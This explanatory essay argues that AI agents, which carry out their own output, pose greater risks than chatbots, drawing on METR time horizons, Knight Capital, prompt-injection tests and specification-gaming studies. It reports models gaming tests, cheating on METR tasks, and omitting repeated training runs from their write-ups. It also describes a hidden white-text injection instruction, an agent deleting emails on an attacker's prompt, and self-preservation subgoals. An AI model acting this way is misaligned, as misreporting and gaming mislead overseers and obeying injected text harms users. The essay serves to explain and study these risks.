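# AI systems that act on their own: why autonomy changes the risk

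## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions over several steps. Most people first encountered AI as a chatbot, which answers questions with text. Many researchers who worry about AI think that agents change the danger, because a system that can both devise its own methods and carry them out can do harm in ways that a system that only gives information cannot. The historian Yuval Noah Harari put this idea in popular terms at the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos. In the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he calls AI "not just another tool" but an agent, and potentially a "very creative agent". He says that a person holding a knife chooses whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, while AI is a knife that can make that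 choice itself and invent new kinds of knives.

The image overstates the independence of present-day agents, which seldom choose their own ends. In a University of Michigan working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton write that people mostly set the goal, as when a passenger names the destination, and the system is free to form subgoals and carry out plans. The version of Harari's argument that deserves testing is therefore about the means a system uses when someone asks it for something harmless.

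The contrast between tools and agents is much older than chatbots. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who collects definitions of "agent", found it in a 1984 interview with Steve Jobs. Jobs described the computers of the time as tools that responded to requests, and said the next stage would be agents that anticipated what the user wanted. He expected these agents to mature by the early 1990s. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same contrast to advanced AI.

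### From answering to acting

Suppose a traveller asks a language model how to fly from Geneva to Lisbon on a Friday, and the model can only reply with text. Its developers trained it on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained it further so that its continuations are useful replies. To answer the traveller, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The computation then stops, and nobody has reserved a seat. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but they too produce only text. A model without access to live fares may even recommend a route that the airline dropped last year.

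The traveller still has to open the airline's site, enter the dates, look at the price and type in a card number. These steps are tedious, but each one is a chance to notice that the model picked the wrong Friday. In this debate, a tool is an AI system that returns information and leaves every action to a person.

Developers turn the same model into an agent by surrounding it with software called a harness or scaffolding. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes the result as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes what happened, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs to consult a person. Real Python, a site for programmers, traces the formal version of this pattern to a 2022 paper on ReAct, a method that interleaves written reasoning with actions.

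For the Lisbon trip, the loop runs roughly as follows. The traveller types a goal, such as booking a direct flight on Friday for under 200 francs. The harness passes that text to the model with a list of programs the model may call, such as a fare search, a web browser, an email account and a stored payment card. The model writes a plan. Then, where a chatbot would write its answer, the model writes a command in an agreed format to search two airports on a given date. Ordinary software runs the command. The resulting list of fares goes into the model's input as new text, which the model uses to write its next command.

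If the cheapest fare has risen to 230 francs by the time the payment page loads, the traveller's instruction no longer covers the situation. The agent could look for a flight from another airport, accept a stop in Madrid, pay the extra 30 francs, or go back and ask. The harness records whichever step it takes. This record and any notes the agent saves, such as the traveller's preference for aisle seats, serve as the agent's memory for later steps and perhaps for later trips. The loop ends when the confirmation arrives or when the agent stops to ask a question.

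In both cases the model takes in text and produces text, but a person reads a chatbot's output, while a program executes an agent's. A chatbot and an agent can therefore share every internal parameter, so it makes little sense to ask whether a given model is an agent without asking what surrounds it. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness, the software it can use and the environment it runs in, and warns that a well-trained model can still go wrong because of a badly configured harness or an overly permissive piece of software.

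A system's affordances are the actions open to it. The booking agent's come from its search, browser, email account and card. Engineers usually call these the agent's "tools", which is confusing because in the debate about risk a tool is a whole system that does not act. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person choosing or approving each step. It can vary separately from affordances. An agent that holds the card but must ask before every payment has the same affordances as one that never asks, but less autonomy.

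People in the field still disagree about whether "agent" has a settled meaning. In September 2025, Willison thought the term might finally have a definition agreed on widely enough to make it useful jargon. Five months later, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) started from the premise that no agreed definition existed, and made do with defining an agent as an AI system with software that lets it take actions. Existing definitions do overlap on autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven influential definitions from computer science and found autonomy to be a key property in all of them. They also note that a system gains autonomy only as outside direction becomes weaker or less frequent, which is why they grade autonomy in levels and want oversight to match.

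### What makes a system more or less of an agent

Agency is a matter of degree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three factors: affordances, goal-directedness, and intelligence. Affordances, as defined above, are the scope of a system's actions and its freedom to change things in the world. Goal-directedness is its drive to bring about some outcomes over others. More exactly, a goal-directed system prefers one state of its environment to another when all else is equal, which the paper describes as breaking a symmetry. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning, the use of memory, and reasoning.

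Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness can each be high while another is low. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent yet have no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, but it can only move pieces. A language model fresh from training on human text has a great deal of knowledge but no preference about how the world turns out. Developers typically add goal-directedness afterwards, through training on instructions and on human ratings. A timer that switches a town's street lights has large affordances, because it affects thousands of people, but it has no knowledge or goals.

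Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for real systems, on scales from zero to five, show the same unevenness. They use slightly different dimensions, including "efficacy", a system's power to affect its surroundings, and "generality", the range of tasks it can handle. Waymo's driverless cars score four for efficacy and two for generality, since they move through real traffic but can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without outside software, scores two for efficacy and three for generality. AlphaGo scores one on both, though it beat the best human players at Go.

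Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three factors to pose the dangers that concern them, so removing any one would remove most of the risk of losing control. Their proposal for a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts without acting, depends on this claim. The claim is plausible, but the factors are harder to remove than they may appear. A system can gain affordances through people. A chatbot that can only produce text can still influence its readers, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo for efficacy. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a system confined to a computer has some affordances through its operators. Goal-directedness can also come from outside the model. If the untuned language model is given a goal in its input, it will produce roughly what a person with that goal would have written. If software then executes that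 output, the combined system pursues the goal even though the model on its own had none.

Chai and Railton offer a finer division. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- representation of its environment, its own state and the behaviours available to it
- goal-directedness
- expectation, meaning that it assigns an expected value to each available behaviour
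- decision-making on the strength of those values or other criteria
- planning and self-monitoring across a sequence of actions
- learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened
- autonomy in exercising the other six

A sponge larva ranks low on this list. It can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to anchor on a reef, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust accumulates also ranks low. The booking agent uses all seven capacities, including learning, because the jump in price is a gap between expectation and result. The list mostly leaves out affordances. Chai and Railton describe what goes on inside a system, but the same inner capacities are much more worrying in a system with access to a bank account than in one that plays chess. Bengio and colleagues' coarser scheme is therefore more useful for assessing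 risk.

None of this requires consciousness. Even Harari, who uses the most dramatic language of anyone here, said in the same talk that there is "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything. He also said that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", but this is best read as a remark about behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account does not require human-like mental states. Chai and Railton treat consciousness as separate from their seven capacities, and see little reason to think that existing agents have subjective experience. The argument does not require malice either, because the catastrophes that Bengio and colleagues describe come from systems trying to achieve their goals.

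### The argument as four premises

With the terms in place, the argument comes down to four premises.

1. **Action removes a human check.** A tool's mistake does nothing until a person acts on it. An agent's mistake takes effect as soon as software runs the command, and the traveller learns about the wrong Friday from the receipt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives this as the reason agents pose heightened risks: people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure causes harm.

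2. **Creativity makes the actions hard to foresee.** Creativity here means the ability to find workable means that nobody specified or foresaw. Users want this. As Chai and Railton observe, a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to dictate every manoeuvre. But a person who leaves the means open cannot list in advance all the means to forbid.

3. **Planning yields unwanted subgoals.** A subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with the goal it was given. An agent told to secure a cheap seat might hold three seats on different flights while it compares them. Bengio and colleagues worry about subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

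4. **Partial autonomy does not restore the check.** Under partial autonomy the system decides some steps and a person decides, approves or watches the rest. This looks like the obvious remedy. The premise is that it recovers much less than it promises, because the person approves too quickly, sees too little or arrives too late.

The premises need one another. The street-light timer satisfies the first and worries nobody, because everyone knows what it will do. An inventive tool satisfies the second, and a person can simply decline its strange suggestion. Put the two together and the strange suggestion has already happened. The third premise gives the surprises a direction: if certain subgoals serve nearly every goal, then unforeseen actions will cluster around them, and some of those subgoals set the agent against the people supervising it. That is how the argument gets from a misbooked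 flight to loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. (On evidence published before December 2025, its writers judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas.)

The premises also differ in what could refute them. The first is close to true by definition, since autonomy means removing approvals, but how much those approvals helped is an open question, given that people also act on bad advice without thinking. The second and third are claims about how capable systems search and plan, and experiments can provide evidence about them. The fourth matters more than its place in the list suggests, because if a modest amount of supervision reliably caught the bad actions, someone could accept the other three and still see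 no reason to avoid building agents.

### What agents can do as of December 2026

AI agents can now book flights. *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (Bell, 2026) reported in September that Meta's Muse agent can shop, send emails and plan trips for its user. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) described another agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. easyJet says its customers in the United Kingdom can authorise bookings by Muse, according to Airways' *easyJet Says Muse Can Book Trips With Customer Approval*. But United Airlines has banned third-party agents from booking and handling reservations, as *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (Menon, 2026) reported in November. The ban makes the distinction between finding a flight and booking one part of an airline's rules. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*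 (Stoltz, 2026) responded to it with advice on using AI to find fares.

In early 2026, software work accounted for nearly half of the actions that Anthropic sampled from agents running on its models through its public interface. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was describing agents as rapidly becoming more powerful, common and economically important, and their ecosystem as generally lacking standard safety practices. Agents are also completing longer tasks. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, listed independent projects lasting several days among the things AI could not do. Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

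## What changes when a system carries out its own output

In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to design advanced AI with safe goals, Holden Karnofsky described a tool and an agent whose programs differ in one line. Both programs first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, reporting the winning action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that scored well. The agent executes the winning action. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage.

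Google Maps was his example of a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated how different a system that only predicts is from one that acts. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, pointed out that anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to a system that only predicts. The master program would keep asking for the best next move and making it. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he thought neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. The harness around a booking agent is a master program in Tallinn's sense, and developers now write harnesses routinely. A harness replaces the person who read the display, so what developers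 lose by using one depends on what that person did.

### Errors compound

When a person carries out a system's output, they can catch mistakes between steps. Suppose a job takes $n$ steps, an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step spoils the job. If the steps fail independently, the agent finishes the job with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time over 10 steps and about 37% of the time over 100.

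This simple version is too gloomy, because agents notice some of their own mistakes. An agent that searches the wrong date may see the date in the results and search again. If it catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance that a given step does lasting damage falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the chance of finishing becomes

$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n.$$

With nine in ten errors repaired, the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. For an agent that is right 99% of the time per step, the figures are:

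| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Repairing nine errors in ten makes jobs ten times as long feasible at the same success rate. It doesn't stop the decline.

In the tool arrangement, part of $r$ comes from the user, who reads each list of fares before acting on it. Removing the user lowers $r$, though not to zero, by an amount that depends on how well the agent checks its own work. The agent will probably be worst at catching its most serious errors. If it misreads "Friday", it will search for flights, compare fares and pay for a ticket on the wrong date, and each step will look consistent with the one before. The traveller, who knows when the wedding is, would notice the mistake at once. Errors of this kind also break the assumption of independence,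 because one early mistake makes many later steps wrong.

Karnofsky expected people to remove human review gradually. In his account, a developer could let an AI skip particular reviews once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. This is sensible but takes more evidence than one might think. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. 300 clean trials therefore rule out error rates much above 1%, but even with a 1% error rate per step, most 100-step jobs would fail.

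### How long a job agents can finish

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its statistical model predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run unattended. Many readers misunderstand this because of the name. Agents usually complete the tasks several times faster than people do.

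To get the number, METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks with no reliable human time it uses an estimate. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection by a third to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

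$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is always shorter.

When METR (2026) examined its own modelling assumptions in March, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Since then, the better models have begun to exceed what the test can reliably measure. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. Later that month it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,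 whose result depended on how the evaluators treated cheating, according to a July report by the technology news site eWEEK (2026). The horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The lower figure is more useful to someone considering delegating work, since few people want a job finished by cheating. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was also describing those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

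None of these numbers is precise. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It changed the estimate of how long the horizon takes to double by less than 10%, so the pace of improvement is better established than the horizon at any given moment.

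#### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple reading of METR's results, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. Success would then halve with every additional horizon's worth of work:

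$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is $p^n$ again, with $n$ counting minutes instead of steps, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 3.9 hours at 80% and about 10 minutes at 99%.

METR's results loosely fit a constant failure rate. Its standard curve gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, far below the 3.9 hours a constant rate would predict. But the curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on trivially short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2, much closer to the 2.9 that a constant rate would then predict. METR also tried a Weibull survival curve, which lets the failure rate rise, fall or stay constant as a task goes on. It predicted results on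 unseen tasks about as well as the standard curve did, so the overall shape of the data doesn't settle which curve is right.

Results on individual tasks are harder to explain with a constant failure rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt for about a third, failed on every attempt for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, nearly all of these tasks would show mixed results. An agent with an even chance on each attempt would pass six out of six attempts on only one task in 64. Some tasks were evidently easy for GPT-5 and others impossible, although people needed similar amounts of time for them.

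In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the failure rate per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would have 15 times the exposure to failure of a 2-minute task. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

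So the constant rate is a reasonable rule of thumb for averages but a poor guide to a particular job. An owner who knew which jobs an agent always gets right could safely stop checking those, but this is hard to know in advance, especially for a job the agent has never attempted.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and have a clear standard of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure works out at about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, so part of the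 gap may come from the extrapolation. But METR's own research has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

METR's time horizon also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. METR counts a run as a failure whether the agent stops halfway and reports a problem or deletes the wrong files, though the second is much worse for the owner of the files. An agent may already have acted on a bad answer that the user of a tool could have thrown away.

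### Speed outruns correction

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that control depends on timing. To correct a machine, a person has to learn what it is doing, decide that something is wrong, and step in before the action is over. If the action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", the only protection left is to have given the machine the right purpose at the start. Wiener doubted that people reliably do this, and compared them to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop.

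One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Four months later, Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it appears to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer supplied. He said that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in.

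Samuel was right about the machines of 1960, but his reply doesn't address most of Wiener's argument. A machine with no will of its own can still carry out instructions that differ slightly from what its owner wanted, and do so too fast for anyone to stop it. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions even allow for the problem Wiener had in mind, since a programmer can write rules without working out all their consequences.

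The American brokerage Knight Capital demonstrated this on August 1, 2012, with software that was not intelligent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, reconstructed the events in a 2013 order. Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Before the market opened that day, the firm had installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician had missed one of the eight. The new code reused an old switch, which on the missed server still activated a function that Knight had abandoned years earlier. That function no longer tracked how much of an order it had filled, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges.

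In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $170,000 a second. People were present throughout. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to the error, but the firm did not treat such emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses started, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

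This was hardly a malfunction of the kind Samuel had set aside, because every server ran the code that people had installed on it. The regulator faulted Knight for lacking adequate automatic controls on its orders. Even a crude, inexpensive cap on the firm's total exposure would have limited the damage by halting trading within minutes. The case is strong evidence against relying on a person to stop a fast process, but weaker evidence that fast processes are uncontrollable. An automatic control can act as fast as the process it limits if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it. That was easy for a stockbroker's losses, but it is harder when an agent can pursue its task by means that nobody listed.

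A language-model agent is much slower than a trading router, since it may need several seconds to write each command. A person could follow one agent at that pace, at least for a while. But companies can run many copies at once, and the savings come largely from not having someone read their output.

### Some actions cannot be undone

Wiener's phrase joined "fast" to "irrevocable", and irrevocability matters even for slow machines. The calculation about error recovery assumed that an agent could repair any error it noticed, but some errors can't be repaired. The agent can rerun a search for the wrong date, but it can't unsend an email and may not be able to refund a ticket. If one error in five is irreversible, $r$ can never exceed 80%, however carefully the agent checks its work. Over 100 steps at 99% each, the best possible success rate is then about 82%.

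People using a tool tend to take more care over the steps that matter most. A traveller may click through a dozen fares without much thought and then read the payment page twice. In the basic agent loop, the commands to search and to pay are both lines of text, and the harness runs them the same way. Developers can restore the distinction by making the harness require approval before certain commands, provided they identify those commands correctly. That is hard for a command like sending an email, which can be harmless or disastrous depending on its content and recipient.

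In its 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of sampled actions as irreversible, but a long job can still have a high chance of including one. If these actions were spread randomly, a job of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as writing to customers, so many jobs would contain none and some would contain several.

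In 2011, Tallinn feared changes to the world on a far larger scale that people could neither correct nor reverse. He gave the example of a master program that repeatedly queries a powerful predictor about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to seize power than about someone connecting it to a program with a destructive goal. Nothing that agents have done so far comes close to either outcome. But in both scenarios, as with the non-refundable ticket, finding the mistake afterwards would not help.

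### Text can turn into instructions

Karnofsky's tool took its data set D as fixed. It could recommend collecting more data, and a person would decide whether to do so. An agent adds to D on every turn, because whatever it reads goes into the model's input, including web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote.

Attackers can exploit a system that carries out its own output, because a language model receives its owner's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark which part is which and train models to respect the marking, but commands don't arrive through a separate channel that outsiders can't reach. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a hotel's page might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the reader's recent emails to a certain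 address.

A chatbot that summarises a page containing an attacker's instruction to send emails may give its user a strange or misleading answer. That can do harm, particularly if the answer includes a malicious link, but the user still has to click on it. If a booking agent follows the same instruction, the software running the agent sends the emails. The attacker can in effect use whatever the owner has given the agent access to, including the inbox, the payment card and the passwords saved in the browser. An ordinary email assistant has the combination of features that Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, has warned about since 2025: access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out.

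*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the results of 123 test attacks on an agent that operates a web browser. Without special defences, 23.6% of them succeeded. In one, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. New defences cut the success rate to 11.2%.

Three months later, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gave results from a set of especially strong attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had developed. Attackers succeeded against the new model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100, and competing models did worse.

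An attacker's chance of success compounds over repeated attempts, as an agent's chance of error does over many steps. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 10 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, close to the measured rate, and at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rate for 100 attempts is only 63%, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried. As with METR's tasks, the average includes cases that nearly always have the same outcome. An attacker who can find the weak cases will do better than the average, and planting text on many web pages costs very little. Newer models may well be more resistant, but an agent that reads thousands of pages a week could still be at risk even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

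In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft to involve a company's own AI tool. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). According to Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). Segal thought the other steps needed no AI.

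Much of the operation was ordinary deception, so AI does not explain the whole loss. A hijacked tool is dangerous because the attackers can do whatever it had permission to do, whether they planted text for it to read or got in some other way. Thefts of cryptocurrency are also unusually hard to reverse because no bank can cancel a transfer once it is final.

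## How inventive systems find means nobody foresaw

An agent can surprise its owner even when no attacker is involved. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest way from Geneva to Lisbon. Every ticket to Lisbon costs at least 200 francs, but a ticket to Madeira with a change of planes in Lisbon costs 140. Buying that ticket and leaving the airport in Lisbon, which frequent flyers call hidden-city ticketing, saves at least 60 francs. Many airlines forbid this, and when a passenger misses one flight they may cancel the rest of the booking, including the flight home. Some travellers would be delighted that the agent had found the trick, but it would not suit anyone with a suitcase in the hold, which would continue to Madeira.

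Agents find unforeseen plans by searching. The agent generates candidate plans, scores each one against the goal, and keeps the best. It may write out several plans before it acts, or try a command and see the result. The score may be a price, the share of tests a program passes, or the model's own judgement. The creative step is generating the candidates, which may include workable plans that the owner would not have thought of.

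The same process produces both the brilliant plan and the unwanted one. If the score is the ticket price, the Madeira ticket scores best whether or not the traveller checks a suitcase, because luggage doesn't affect the score. A developer could add penalties for checked luggage and for endangering the return flight, but only after somebody has thought of those problems.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system is more likely to find plans nobody foresaw as its search becomes more powerful. A weak search mostly finds plans that a person might have tried, but a stronger one also finds "creative" plans, some of which meet the stated test of success in ways that the person who wrote the test would have rejected. Bostrom was responding to the proposal to build tools instead of agents, and he pointed out that a powerful tool also searches for plans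 and so can produce the same surprises.

One of his examples comes from the researchers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They withheld the capacitor that such circuits normally need. The winning circuit looked as though it could not work. It turned out to be a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them, so it would have been useless in a room without computers.

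### Larger searches find rarer plans

A small calculation shows how much the size of a search matters. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the score, and that such a plan outscores every honest plan. An agent that draws $n$ plans at random and carries out the best will choose an exploit whenever it has drawn at least one, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

The probability is about 1% with 10 plans, about 63% with 1,000, and about 99% with 5,000. The agent draws from the same stock of plans in each case. An owner who tests it only on small searches would probably never see the problem.

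The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that cheating scores higher than any honest plan. Suppose instead that one plan in 100 is honest and scores higher than the exploit. The agent then chooses the exploit only if it draws the exploit and none of the better honest plans, which has probability $0.99^n-0.989^n$.

| Plans searched | Chance of choosing an exploit if it beats every honest plan | Chance if one plan in 100 is honest and beats it |
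|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | under 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 99% | practically zero |

Under the second assumption, a large search is safer than a small one because it almost always finds a legitimate solution that scores higher than the exploit. The danger of more computing power therefore depends on whether the highest-scoring plan available is one nobody wants, which an owner often cannot tell before running the search.

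Other assumptions can fail too. A rate of one in 1,000 may be an average over very different tasks. The average would be the same if nine tasks in ten had no flaw the agent could find and, in the tenth, one plan in 100 exploited a flaw. A search of 1,000 plans would then end in an exploit on only about 10% of tasks. Language models also repeat themselves, so 1,000 samples may contain far fewer than 1,000 different plans. With guided search, however, an agent that sees its scores and refines whatever did well can reach a rare exploit in far fewer attempts than random sampling would take.

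### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The usual example is schools that teach to the exam.

In a simple model of the law, a plan's score is $S=V+E$, where $V$ is its real value to the owner and $E$ is the error in the score. Picking the plan with the highest $S$ favours both high value and high error. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, error accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over a typical plan. A larger search still benefits the owner, but the winner's real value rises on average only half as much as its score. The outcome is worse when $E$ is occasionally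 enormous, as it is for a plan that earns full marks without doing the work. Plans then win mainly because of error, and further search may add nothing of value.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a technique for training language models that would beat a strong existing method. When they struggled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation could make a useless method look better. If the results of such runs follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

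Bengio and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to instructions. They compare giving an AI system a goal to drafting a law, since people with enough at stake will work hard to find a reading that fits the law's wording but defeats its purpose. In their view, the computing power a system uses for planning can amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions into a disaster. The amplification follows from the calculation about search size, provided that the unintended reading scores best. The severity of the harm depends on the system's affordances.

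### From falling towers to fake compilers

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a goal or score in a way its author did not intend. Machine learning researchers, who often call it reward hacking, have swapped stories about it for decades. When they bred simulated creatures for speed, evolution produced tall towers that gained speed by falling over. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding points, and the program circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20% higher than human players, even though its boat caught fire. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind gathered dozens of these cases and in 2020 called specification gaming the flip side of AI ingenuity. These anecdotes show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

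Recent experiments come closer to measuring a rate of gaming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. The researchers withheld a second set of tests, which combined the same features as real users would but added no requirements. A program that meets the specification should pass both sets, so they measured gaming as the difference between the two pass rates.

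The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On the hidden tests, Anthropic's agent Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the search strategy used with it. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

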